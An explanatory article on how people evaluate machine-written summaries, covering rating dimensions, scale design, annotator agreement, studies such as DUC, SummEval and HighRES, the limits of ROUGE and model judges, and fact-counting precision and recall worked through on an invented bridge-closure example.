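# Human evaluation of machine-written summaries: what judges score, how facts are counted, and what it costs

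## The parts of a human evaluation study

In automatic summarization, a computer program writes a short text that carries the important content of a longer one. In human evaluation, people judge how well the program has done this. Researchers use these judgements to compare summarization systems and to find out whether they can trust cheaper automatic scores. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that researchers still regard human judgement as the gold standard for long generated texts, and increasingly use it to test language models that act as judges.

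The source is the document, or set of documents, that a summary condenses. A reference is a human-written summary of the same source that researchers keep for comparison. The candidate summary, or candidate, is the machine-written summary under evaluation. Older papers often call the reference a "model" and the candidate a "peer". An annotator is a person who judges candidates, and a model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score text in an annotator's place.

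References come from different sources. *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen's doctoral thesis from Heidelberg, describes two large collections of news articles that supply many of them. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference is the list of highlights that the news site published with the article. In XSum, it is the article's own first sentence, which sometimes contains facts missing from the rest of the text. A system that is given only the rest cannot match such a reference without adding facts that the text doesn't support.

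### The Alder bridge

Take an invented news report, reduced to its facts. The Alder bridge closed on Monday. Inspectors found cracks in two cables. Repairs will take six weeks and cost 4 million dollars. Nobody was hurt. The bridge opened in 1962. That is the source. The reference contains all of these facts except the opening year. The candidate reads:

> The Alder bridge, opened in 1962, closed on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two cables. The bridge has been shut since Monday. Repairs will take six months. Nobody was hurt. The mayor has resigned.

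Every sentence is grammatical. The second is a repeat, because the first already gives the closure and the day. "Six months" is a contradiction, because the repairs in the source take six weeks. The mayor's resignation is an unsupported claim, not a contradiction, because the source doesn't mention a mayor. The mayor may have resigned. The candidate summary also omits the cost.

The year 1962 is a subtler case. It does not appear in the reference, so an annotator needs the source to see that it is right.

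### What annotators judge, and against what evidence

A dimension is a quality that annotators score separately. Informativeness is how much of the source's important content the summary includes. Redundancy is needless repetition within the summary. Fluency is whether the sentences are grammatical and read naturally, even if they are false. Factuality is whether the claims are true, judged against the evidence specified in the protocol (the study's written rules). If the source is the only evidence allowed, factuality is usually called faithfulness. Many studies also score coherence, which is how well the sentences fit together.

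Studies don't use the names of these criteria consistently. "Relevance" is often another name for informativeness, and "consistency" for faithfulness, but Steen mentions a study that scored both informativeness and relevance, using one for coverage of the key points and the other for agreement in the details.

An annotator can judge fluency and redundancy from the candidate alone. Judging informativeness also requires reading either the source or a reference, and the reference is much shorter. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly comparison of summarization systems that the US standards institute NIST ran from 2001 to 2007, used references for this purpose for a time. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau) describes the procedure. A person read the documents and wrote a 100-word reference, which software then split into units about a clause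 long. For each unit, a judge marked every candidate sentence that expressed any of the unit's facts, then estimated, in steps of 20 percent, how much of the unit's meaning those sentences conveyed together. The candidate's score was the average of these estimates over all units.

In 2003 DUC had four human summaries for each set of documents but no criterion for choosing one as the reference. When judges scored the remaining human summaries against the chosen one, some scored as low as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while some machine summaries reached 0.5. Nenkova and Passonneau argue that this happened because no single best summary exists. Competent writers pick different facts, and comparison with one reference penalises those who picked differently from its writer.

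A factuality study can check summaries against the source alone or against the source plus outside knowledge. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used automatic fact-checkers to compare human references with the output of five language models under both rules. When the checkers used only the source, the human references scored below the models' average on one of five datasets, a collection of science news whose instructions invite writers to explain technical terms. Their scores recovered when the checkers could also use outside knowledge, so much of what the source-only rule had penalized was evidently true background. In the Alder candidate, an annotator following a source-only protocol rejects the claim that the mayor resigned, while one who may use other news reports has to look for a report of it.

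### The form of the judgement

Annotators can give their verdict in several forms. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) lists rating scales, pairwise choice, yes/no checks of single sentences, and checks for content units that come from a reference. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) adds ranking and best-worst scaling, in which annotators pick only the best and the worst of a set. Put to the Alder candidate, the questions look like this:

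| Form | Question to the annotator | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How repetitive is this summary? | A number from 1 to 5 |
| Yes/no | Does the source support "The mayor has resigned"? | Yes or no |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two summaries of the bridge report is better? | One of the two, or neither |
| Ranking | Put these five summaries in order of quality. | An order |
| Best-worst scaling | Which of these is the best, and which the worst? | Two picks |
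| Count | How many of the reference's facts does this summary contain? | A whole number |

The rating scale, often called a Likert scale, is the most common of these methods. Judges score each candidate separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) summarises critics' objections that such scales are unintuitive, that annotators using them agree poorly, and that most ordinary statistics do not suit them because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

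Annotators who compare summaries don't have to decide what a 3 means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates. Four candidates make six possible pairs, and ten make 45. A knockout tournament between four candidates needs only three comparisons, but it leaves the order of the losers unknown. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. The winner of a pair may still be a bad summary, so some studies let the annotator answer "neither".

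The wording of a question also affects how judges answer. Asking how much better summary A is than summary B, for example, biases them towards A. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* also cites evidence that annotators who score several dimensions in one sitting don't score them independently. Separate sittings make the scores more independent, but they cost more.

### The annotators, and how researchers combine their answers

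Annotators may be crowd workers (people paid for small tasks on an online platform), students, subject experts, or the summary's intended readers. Medical texts usually call for experts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists received four summaries of the research on each clinical question, one by a fellow specialist and three by AI systems, in shuffled order. The estimated time in the instructions was five hours for five questions, or about 15 minutes per summary. Shuffling is standard practice because knowing which summary came from a machine may bias an annotator's judgment.

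Several annotators often judge the same candidate. Inter-annotator agreement is how closely their judgements match, usually corrected for the matches expected by chance. Researchers then combine the judgements by averaging ratings, taking a majority vote on yes/no answers, and converting choices or rankings into win rates, the share of comparisons that a system wins.

Studies use the fact counts to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of the candidate's facts that are in the reference, so it falls when the candidate adds facts the reference lacks. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that are in the candidate, so it falls when the candidate omits them. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure, so a candidate with very poor recall scores poorly even if its precision is perfect.

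Liu and colleagues made all of these choices in one study, and their choice of what to rate affected whether humans or models came out ahead. Three crowd workers judged each sample, a human reference and five model outputs shown in random order without labels. They rated every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. The workers ranked the human reference above any given model in 66 to 90 percent of cases. In the ratings, the human writers led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 of a point, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25.

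A study with a similar design got the opposite result. For *References Matter* (2025), researchers in Munich and Utrecht hired three master's students in computational linguistics to rate human and machine summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. The language models generally scored higher than the human writers. Claude 3.5, for example, averaged 4.75 for coherence, while the human writers averaged 4.54. The two studies used different texts, models and annotators, so their results do not strictly conflict, but neither study shows that people or machines write better summaries in general.

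### Judging the text and measuring its usefulness

The evaluations described so far are intrinsic, meaning that annotators assess the summary itself. In an extrinsic evaluation, researchers give people a task, let some of them work from summaries, and measure how they do. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting such studies, calls an evaluation extrinsic when it assesses a text by its effect on something outside the system, such as a user's performance.

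The classic test of whether summaries help people do a task is SUMMAC, a US government evaluation of the late 1990s. Participants decided whether documents were relevant to a topic, or which category they belonged to, using either the full text or a summary. According to NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference*, summaries at 17 percent of the original length halved the time for relevance decisions and lowered their F-score by 5 percent. Summaries at 10 percent cut the time for categorization by 40 percent and lowered the F-score by 14 percent. Neither drop in F-score was statistically significant, but the 14 percent drop is large enough that a bigger experiment would be needed before dismissing it.

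Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, repeated the idea with neural systems and three tasks. Each news text came in ten versions: the original, a human summary and eight machine summaries. No participant saw two versions of the same text within a task. In the first task, participants answered questions about the text. Summaries cut the time by about 60 percent, but when the questions came from the full article, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 51 to 24 percent. In the second task, participants assigned subject tags, and summaries cut the time from 73 seconds to 30 with no loss of correctness. In the third task, participants rated how similar two articles were. Summaries again made them faster. Compared with the full text, their ratings were more accurate with human summaries but slightly less accurate on average across all summaries.

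A summary can be useful for one purpose and poor for another. GPT-3's summaries, which were general and short on detail, ranked second for tagging and second to last for answering questions. These systems are old and their ranking no longer matters much, but the disagreement between tasks is a reason to doubt any single figure for usefulness. Extrinsic studies are also rare. Steen explains that they need people who can do the task and have time for it, and that many summaries don't serve one definite task.

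In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked the people who needed the information to judge the summaries. Their 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, typed in questions from their own work. For each question, the software retrieved ten paper abstracts, and two language models each wrote one summary with the volunteer's professional profile in the prompt and one without it. The volunteer then chose between the four summaries in a knockout tournament. In the final round, the personalised summary won 79 of 125 decided contests. The volunteers were still judging the text, since nobody measured what they did with the answers. Agreement between annotators is not a sign of quality in this design, because a nurse and a materials scientist should want different summaries.

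### Why word-overlap scores did not replace people

All this labour would be unnecessary if a program could do the scoring. The best-known attempt is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words and word sequences that a candidate shares with one or more references, and researchers usually report the result as recall or an F-score, calculated over word sequences instead of facts. ROUGE is cheap and repeatable, but it does not measure meaning. If the reference is "Repairs will take six weeks", the incorrect "Repairs will take six months" earns nearly full credit because only one word differs, while the correct "The work will last a month and a half" earns almost none.

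The score depends heavily on who wrote the reference. *References Matter* took news articles with eleven human summaries each and scored every summary against the others. On the variant of ROUGE that counts single words, which uses a 100-point scale, human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average, while the outputs of all the systems were less than 20 points apart. Most datasets offer only one reference per article, and swapping it for another equally good one often changed the order of the systems. Individual scores from ROUGE and the other automatic measures in the study correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings. ROUGE nevertheless appeared in 79 percent of the recent summarization papers that the study surveyed.

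When Pu and colleagues compared whole systems instead of single summaries, ROUGE had correlations of around 0.9 or higher with how well readers could answer questions from the systems' summaries. The correlations for tagging and similarity were much weaker, and with only eight systems they could easily have arisen by chance.

Models have more recently been tried as judges, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the experiment by Cachola and colleagues, two model judges matched the volunteers' choices no better than chance, even with the reader's profile in the prompt. (ROUGE did little better, but the test was hardly fair because its only references were the titles of the retrieved papers.) Both judges were open models well behind the best current ones. Liu and colleagues used five much stronger models and barred each from scoring its own output. To check the models' verdict, they also had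 to pay crowd workers. The two groups reached the same overall verdict, with the human references winning 70 to 95 percent of the comparisons.

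## Rating informativeness, fluency and redundancy on scales

Many of today's rating forms for summaries go back to five questions that NIST wrote for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2005*, sets out the version for that year, when 31 groups entered systems. Each system had to answer a complex question in at most 250 words, drawing on 25 to 50 newspaper articles. Judges then scored the language of every summary on five points:

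- Grammaticality: the text has no sentence fragments, missing words, capitalization errors or stray formatting.
- Non-redundancy: nothing is repeated needlessly, whether a sentence, a fact, or a full name where a pronoun would do.
- Referential clarity: the reader can tell who or what each noun and pronoun stands for, and what part each person plays in the story.
- Focus: every sentence has something to do with the rest.
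- Structure and coherence: the sentences build on one another and are more than "a heap of related information".

The scale ran from 1 (very poor) through 2 (poor), 3 (barely acceptable) and 4 (good) to 5 (very good).

Judges can answer all five questions without the source or a reference. A judge who reads only the Alder candidate can fault the second sentence for repeating the closure. The judge can also mark down the last sentence on referential clarity, because nothing explains what the mayor has to do with the bridge, and on focus, because the resignation is unrelated to everything else. But the judge cannot know that "six months" is wrong or that the cost is missing.

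NIST scored content separately as "responsiveness", meaning how much of the information in the summary helped to answer the question. In earlier years this score had also covered readability, so a low mark could mean missing facts or clumsy prose. From 2005, judges were to count poor language only where it stopped information from getting across. They also had to give each of the five marks to at least one summary per topic. This spread the marks out but made them relative, so a 5 meant only that a summary was among the best for its topic. NIST therefore converted the marks to ranks before averaging them across topics.

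The results show why it was worth scoring language quality separately from responsiveness. NIST entered a trivial baseline that returned the first 250 words of the newest article. Among the 32 automatic systems, it ranked first on four of the five language questions, because a journalist had written its text, but 29th on responsiveness. A system from the Information Sciences Institute ranked first on responsiveness and last on grammaticality. Many systems with neighbouring ranks were statistically tied, but the baseline was significantly better than this system on grammaticality and significantly worse on responsiveness. Dang (2006) adds in *DUC 2005* that judges saw all the summaries for a topic, including the one they had written themselves, without names and in random order.

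A year later the Document Understanding Conference kept the five questions and the five-point scale. Each summary now received seven scores, one for each language question, one for content responsiveness and one for overall responsiveness.

Later researchers mostly shortened DUC's list of five questions. *HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) reviewed 26 recent summarization papers and found that 11 reported no human evaluation. Researchers who judged language usually asked for a single score, and they no longer asked about referential clarity. *MeanSum* (Chu and Liu, 2019) kept all five questions for summaries of customer reviews but treated them as aspects of fluency. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reused DUC's wording for two of the questions, renaming "structure and coherence" to coherence and "grammaticality" to fluency.

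### The same words with different meanings

In this shortening, the names of the dimensions came apart from their definitions. The table shows where five studies put content, repetition and grammar.

| Study | Content | Needless repetition | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang | Responsiveness: information that helps to answer the question | Non-redundancy | Grammaticality |
| Chu and Liu | Information: how well the summary pulls together what the reviews say | Part of fluency | Part of fluency |
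| Hardy and colleagues | Coverage: all the important information is there. Informativeness: only important information is there | No question of its own | Fluency |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Relevance: the summary selects the important content and nothing else | Part of relevance | Fluency |
| Liu and colleagues | Informativeness: the summary captures the key information | Conciseness | Part of coherence |

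"Informativeness" has nearly opposite meanings in two of these rows. Liu and colleagues use it to mean a kind of recall, so the Alder candidate loses marks for leaving out the cost, while Hardy and colleagues use it to mean a kind of precision, so the candidate loses marks for mentioning the mayor. A "summary" that copied the whole bridge report would score very well under the first definition and badly under the second.

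Schemes differ even more in where they penalize repetition. The candidate's second sentence lowers its relevance score under one scheme, its fluency score under another and its conciseness score under a third. (Annotators who count facts must instead decide whether a second mention counts.) Two studies that each report an average fluency of 3.9 may therefore have measured different things. Definitions of coherence differ too. SummEval considers only how the sentences work together, while the guidelines of Liu and colleagues include correct grammar and ease of reading. When their annotators rate a model above a human writer for coherence, the model may simply have made fewer grammatical errors.

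Readers can compare scores for informativeness, fluency or redundancy only if they know the exact question annotators saw, so a study that gives only the dimension's name leaves out part of its result.

### SummEval: one rubric, two groups of judges

Fabbri and colleagues gave the same rubric to crowd workers and to experts. They drew 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail news collection and took the summaries that 16 models from 2017 to 2019 had written of each. Judges rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

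- Coherence: the quality of all the sentences together, as a structured whole.
- Consistency: whether the source supports every statement, with a penalty for invented facts.
- Fluency: the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance: whether the summary selects the important content, with a penalty for redundancy and excess information.

Five crowd workers and three experts each gave every summary four ratings, for a total of 12,800 completed forms. The judges saw the article next to a group of its summaries in random order. Every group included the reference summary to give judges a fixed point of comparison across groups. The workers came from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and had at least 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 97 percent. All three experts had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

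The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The crowd workers reached 0.49, while the experts reached only 0.41 in their first round.

In a second round, an expert rechecked any score that was more than two points from a colleague's if the other two experts' scores were within a point of each other. If the scores were that far apart with no clear outlier, all three experts rechecked theirs. Agreement rose to 0.71. But the experts could see each other's first scores while they revised, so 0.71 measures how far they could settle their differences and doesn't predict how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average. After the second round, the experts still disagreed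 most on relevance and coherence.

The researchers averaged each group's scores for every summary and found almost no correlation between the two groups. The crowd workers agreed with one another moderately well, but they were scoring something different from what the experts were scoring. The scores for three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace suggest what it was. Each cell in the table gives the experts' average first and the crowd workers' second.

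| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, factual errors | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate, but with repeated words and phrases | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts' scores vary with the faults of each summary, while the workers' scores barely change. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers mistook the repetition in the third summary for a factual problem. A simpler explanation is that the workers gave that summary the same middling score on all four scales, since their four averages lie between 2.8 and 3.2.

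The third summary also exposes a weakness in the rubric. It contains the phrase "camera camera camera", and the instructions place redundancy under relevance, but the experts gave it 4.3 for relevance and lowered its fluency score instead. This was sensible, because repeating a word spoils the sentence, whereas repeating a fact wastes space in the summary. But redundancy in this dataset is now spread over two scores, and nobody can recover it from either.

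### Written anchors for the scale

One problem with any rating scale is that judges have their own idea of what a 3 means. DUC gave its judges a word for each point, but judges may still disagree about whether a summary is "good" or "barely acceptable". A written anchor gives more guidance by describing the kind of summary that deserves a given score.

Liu and colleagues defined scores of 1, 3 and 5 for each dimension and left 2 and 4 for cases in between. For informativeness, a summary scoring 1 misses most of the key points, one scoring 3 covers the most important points but omits several secondary details, and one scoring 5 captures all the major points and the key supporting details. To keep the dimensions separate, they told annotators not to lower a summary's coherence score because it is long, or its conciseness score because its grammar is poor.

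Some of these anchors work well for the Alder candidate. It earns about a 3 for conciseness, which the guidelines describe as mostly concise with some redundant phrases, and a 4 or a 5 for coherence. Faithfulness is harder to score. A 3 is for a summary with one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements, and a 1 is for one with multiple claims that are false or that nobody can verify. The candidate has one false claim (six months) and one that the source doesn't support (the mayor). Since two claims count as both "one or two" and "multiple", one careful annotator could give a 3 and another a 1, both following the text. Anchors leave annotators less room to apply their own standards, but somebody has to try them on awkward cases before the study begins. Liu and colleagues did something close to this by having five subject experts score 20 samples each, then using those scores to test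 and calibrate the crowd workers.

### Showing or hiding the source

When annotators rate only fluency and redundancy, showing them the source may make the ratings less accurate, because it can draw their attention to missing or wrong facts. Chu and Liu hid the customer reviews when they asked their five language questions, and showed the reviews only in a separate experiment on content and sentiment.

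Their results also show that such language scores measure little about how well a text summarizes. Workers rated a randomly chosen customer review, which summarized nothing, between 3.94 and 4.23 on the five questions. They rated the summaries from the researchers' own model between 3.74 and 4.13. The random review scored higher on non-redundancy and focus, and was within 0.04 points on the other three questions. The DUC baseline had done well for the same reason, because text that a person wrote in one piece usually reads well, whatever it leaves out.

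To judge content, annotators need something to compare the summary with, and comparing it with a long source is laborious. Hardy and colleagues proposed a method called HighRES, which highlights the important parts of the source. For each of 50 BBC articles, ten crowd workers marked the words they considered important, up to 30 words each, which is slightly more than the length of a typical reference summary in that collection. The article was then shown as a heat map, with darker colour where more people had marked the text. Three other workers compared each summary with this map and used sliders from 1 to 100 to rate the statements "All important information is present in the summary" and "Only important information is in the summary". Since the highlights depend only on the article, researchers can reuse them for any number of systems.

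The ten workers often marked different passages. Their chance-corrected agreement on single words was 0.19, and together they marked 38 percent of the average article. Hardy and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about what matters, which a single reference would hide.

The choice of evidence changed how far apart two systems seemed to be, and in one case which of them was ahead:

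| What the judges compared the summary with | Lead of system A on "only important information" | Lead of system A on "all important information" |
|---|---|---|
| Article with highlights | 6.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Article without highlights | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Reference | 2.5 points | −1.8 points |

System A is TConvS2S, and the other is an older model that can copy words from the source. The wider gap may not be more accurate, because highlights show judges what other people found important and may amplify that view along with the real difference between the systems.

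Hardy and colleagues also report that highlights made judges more consistent, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measure consistency with the coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores divided by their average. With highlights, it fell from 0.75 to 0.67 for system A on the "only important" question and from 0.83 to 0.80 on the "all important" question. For the other system, it stayed at 0.73 on the first question and fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on the second. But the average scores were higher with highlights, and a higher average lowers the coefficient even if judges disagree as much as before. On the "all important" question, system A's average rose from 41 to 50, proportionally more than the coefficient fell. This suggests that the raw scores were more spread out, so the highlights may not have improved agreement.

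### Separate screens and planted summaries

In HighRES, judges saw only the summary when rating its language, and they rated fluency and clarity on separate screens. Fluency meant that the text sounds natural and has no grammatical problems. Clarity, which derives from DUC's referential clarity, meant that the reader can identify every person, place and event and understand what the sentences mean.

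One of the machine summaries shows why Hardy and colleagues wanted ratings for both fluency and clarity. It states that a football manager "has resigned as sunderland manager until the end of the season". The sentence is smooth, and judges gave it 92.8 out of 100 for fluency. But it doesn't make sense, because a resignation isn't temporary, and they gave it 44.3 for clarity.

Across all summaries, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hardy and colleagues call this weak and conclude that researchers should always ask for both, but their results only partly support this. The average scores put the two systems and the human references in the same order on both ratings, and each one's two averages were less than three points apart. Researchers would have learned nothing from the second rating if they wanted to rank the systems, but a good deal if they wanted to find out what was wrong with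 individual summaries.

To catch careless judges, the researchers also planted three summaries of known quality among those to be rated. They left the good one unedited. They built the other two from random sentences in the source, then introduced some grammatical errors into the mediocre one and scrambled the words of the bad one further. They rejected the work of any judge who did not score the three in the right order. For the content ratings, they used a true-or-false question about the article instead.

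Planted texts of this kind show that a judge is paying attention and can recognise broken English, but not that the judge can do the harder task of telling a good summary from a slightly better one. Because current models rarely produce broken English, a planted summary for them would need a subtler fault, such as a fluent sentence that repeats an earlier one in other words.

### How good prose lifts other ratings

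The uniform crowd scores in SummEval are an example of spill-over, where a judge's impression of one quality, or of the whole text, affects the scores for the others. Fluency is a likely cause because readers notice it at once, whereas they notice missing or false content only when they check the source text. The second Buckingham Palace summary fits this pattern. It was well written but factually wrong, and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both.

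Scores that move together aren't proof of spill-over, because some texts are good or bad in every respect. One failed version of Chu and Liu's model could repeat the word "today" dozens of times. Its summaries averaged between 1.84 and 2.02 on all five DUC questions, and the low scores were deserved. To separate the two explanations, researchers need texts with exactly one fault. They could prepare two versions of the Alder candidate, one fully corrected and one with only the "six months" error left in, and give them to different annotators. If the version with the error also scored lower for fluency, that difference would be spill-over, since the two texts read equally well.

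Telling annotators not to let one dimension influence another helps less than one might hope. Liu and colleagues give this instruction, but their annotators fill in all four scores for a summary while seeing all six summaries. Using separate screens, or separate groups of annotators for language and content, makes it harder for one judgement to influence another.

Spill-over is one reason why a single question about overall preference can give a different answer from separate ratings. The other is that judges who pick the better of two summaries must decide for themselves how much each quality matters. Suppose summary A scores 5 for coherence and 3 for informativeness, and summary B scores 4 for coherence and 5 for informativeness. B has the higher average, but a reader who wants something pleasant to skim may still prefer A without making an error. The preference may also depend on length,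 tone or layout, which the usual dimensions don't measure. Overall preference is the right question for researchers who want to know which summary people would choose, but they can't tell from the answer why people would choose it.

### Human writers against five models of 2026

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these rating studies. Their crowd workers preferred the human references overall but rated two of the five models higher on coherence. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The workers judged summaries of 1,820 sources from five datasets, which covered Chinese web novels, research papers with their news write-ups, groups of news articles on one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Each source had six summaries, and three workers rated each summary on four dimensions, for a total of about 131,000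 ratings.

The human writers scored higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness, and these differences were statistically significant. On conciseness, the human writers differed significantly only from Gemini.

The leads in average rating are at most about half a point, even though win rates are as high as 90 percent. The win rates come from the overall rankings, which don't measure how much better one summary is than another. A writer who is slightly better nearly every time will have a small lead in average rating and a very high win rate, so neither figure can replace the other.

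The main text reports an inter-annotator alpha of at least 0.7, which is high for crowd workers. According to the appendix, the researchers first tested candidates on the 20 samples that the experts had scored. Candidates had to reach a correlation of 0.65 with the expert on every dimension, and only 167 of 787 passed. During the work, the researchers calculated alpha after every 20 samples and sent reminders about the guidelines whenever it fell below 0.70. They also excluded annotators whose scores had a correlation below 0.60 with those of the others. The published alphas, between 0.70 and 0.84, cover only the ratings left after these exclusions.

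The researchers managed the work to reach 0.7, so meeting that target partly reflects how they managed it. This is legitimate quality control, and the contrast with SummEval suggests that it matters. SummEval admitted workers by approval rate, with a stricter threshold than the 85 percent Liu and colleagues required, and got scores unrelated to the experts'. But the researchers' procedure also means that the ratings come from people who already judged summaries much as the experts did. A random sample of readers might weigh fluency more heavily.

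Several earlier studies had favoured the models. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu, Gao and Wan concluded from a 2023 preference study that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary, and other work found models broadly equal to freelance writers. Models are far stronger in 2026 than they were in 2023, so their progress cannot explain why human writers now do better. The difference must come from the texts, the references, the annotators or the questions.

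Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies mainly to the questions judges were asked. They argue that asking for a single overall preference, as earlier studies often did, lets fluent prose make up for thin content. But their own win rates are also overall judgements, and these clearly favour the human writers. The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, because their annotators ranked the summaries only after scoring each one for informativeness and faithfulness. Scoring first may have made them give content more weight than they would have done unprompted. Asking half the annotators to rank first and score afterwards would test this directly.

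The quality of the references probably matters as well. In SummEval, the human references from CNN/DailyMail scored 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while the model BART scored 4.18 and 4.25 and also led on the other two dimensions. Those references were bullet points strung together, some with links to other stories, so beating them is weak evidence that a model can beat a competent writer. When Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly on all five datasets. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 24 summaries per dataset, but it is evidence against the idea that the original references were unusually good, or that the models had gained an unfair advantage by seeing them in training.

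Source length may also matter, since much of the earlier work used short news articles. On the research papers, model judges rated human writers 0.18 higher for informativeness on the shortest third of the sources and 0.54 higher on the longest third. For coherence, they rated the summarizing models slightly higher than human writers on the shortest papers and lower on the longest. Because these scores come from models rather than people, they are only weak evidence that length matters.

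The instructions given to the models also affected the results, but human summaries still won most comparisons. On a smaller set of 120 sources, human summaries beat the models on informativeness in 75 percent of comparisons when the models had only a one-sentence request, 71 percent when they had detailed instructions, and 66 percent when they were told to list the main claims and their evidence before writing. All the outputs date from between March and mid-May 2026. Newer models have appeared since, so the gaps may no longer be the same size.

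### When nearly every summary is fluent

A scale stops being useful when almost every text scores at the top. This ceiling effect has been a problem for fluency ratings for years. In DUC 2005, nearly all human writers and systems scored well on non-redundancy, and the two weakest human writers did not differ significantly from any of the 32 automatic systems. In SummEval, 13 of the 17 systems in the results had average fluency scores between 4.74 and 4.94, while their coherence averages ranged from 3.20 to 4.18. A baseline that copies the article's first three sentences had the highest fluency score.

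Differences near the top of the scale depend on very few judgements. BART scored 4.90 for fluency and the copying baseline 4.94. With three experts and 100 articles, each average comes from 300 marks, so raising 12 of BART's marks by one point would close the gap. A few strict or careless ratings could reverse it. The clustering of scores near the top also lowers chance-corrected measures of agreement, even when judges hardly ever differ.

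Researchers can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. A finer scale, such as the 1-to-100 slider in HighRES, lets annotators record small differences, but this helps only if they can perceive them. Ranking without ties forces annotators to order two summaries even when they are equally fluent, and the order is then noise. DUC's rule that every topic must have at least one 1 and one 5 has the same problem, and the resulting scores don't show whether the summaries as a group were good or bad.

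Narrower questions are often better than a single fluency score. The systems in DUC 2005 did well on grammaticality and non-redundancy but struggled with referential clarity and did very poorly on structure and coherence, and a single score would have hidden these differences. Such faults are also more likely to appear in longer summaries of harder sources. If a short pilot shows that nearly every summary earns a 5 for fluency, researchers can drop the question and have annotators check content instead.

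## Counting facts and computing precision, recall and F-score

Annotators can also check a summary's content by counting facts instead of rating it on a scale. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, Moramarco, Juric and colleagues (2021) asked doctors to count the facts in short summaries of medical reports, then calculated precision, recall, F-score and accuracy from the counts. They expected this method to be more objective and easier to reproduce than other human evaluation.

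### From four counts to four scores

The annotator reads the source and the reference and records four numbers for each candidate:

- R: the facts in the reference.
- G: the facts in the candidate (G stands for "generated").
- R&G: the facts that the two texts have in common.
- C: the facts in the candidate that are correct, judged against the source.

The researchers then calculate the scores:

- Precision = R&G / G
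- Recall = R&G / R
- F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Accuracy = C / G

The Alder reference has five facts. The candidate has six, if the annotator ignores the second mention of the closure.

| Fact | In the reference | In the candidate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors found cracks in two cables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
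| Nobody was hurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs will take six weeks | Yes | No | |
| Repairs will cost 4 million dollars | Yes | No | |
| The bridge opened in 1962 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs will take six months | No | Yes | No |
| The mayor has resigned | No | Yes | No |

So R = 5, G = 6, R&G = 3 and C = 4. Precision is 3/6, or 0.50, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The F-score is 0.55 and accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67.

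Because the F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a system can't earn a good score just by writing a long summary. Suppose a summary copies a report of 100 facts, five of which make up the whole reference. Its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.05. An ordinary average would give it 0.53, but its F-score is 0.10.

In terms of the counts, the F-score simplifies to 2 × R&G / (R + G), which is 6/11, or about 0.55, for the Alder candidate. Replacing the wrong repair time and the mayor with two true details that the reference omits would raise the candidate's accuracy to 1.00 but leave its F-score unchanged. Because the formula does not include C, a study that reports only the F-score does not show whether the summaries are true.

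Including the opening year lowers the candidate's precision from 0.60 to 0.50, because the year is not in the reference, but raises its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, because the year matches the source. Without the year, the candidate would have five facts, of which three match the reference and the same three are correct. The claim about the mayor also lowers precision from 0.60 to 0.50, but it lowers accuracy too, from 0.80 to 0.67.

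Precision and accuracy together distinguish harmless details from invented ones, which precision alone can't do. If everything in the reference is true, accuracy minus precision is the share of the candidate's facts that are true but missing from the reference, here one in six. One minus accuracy is the share that is wrong or unsupported, here two in six.

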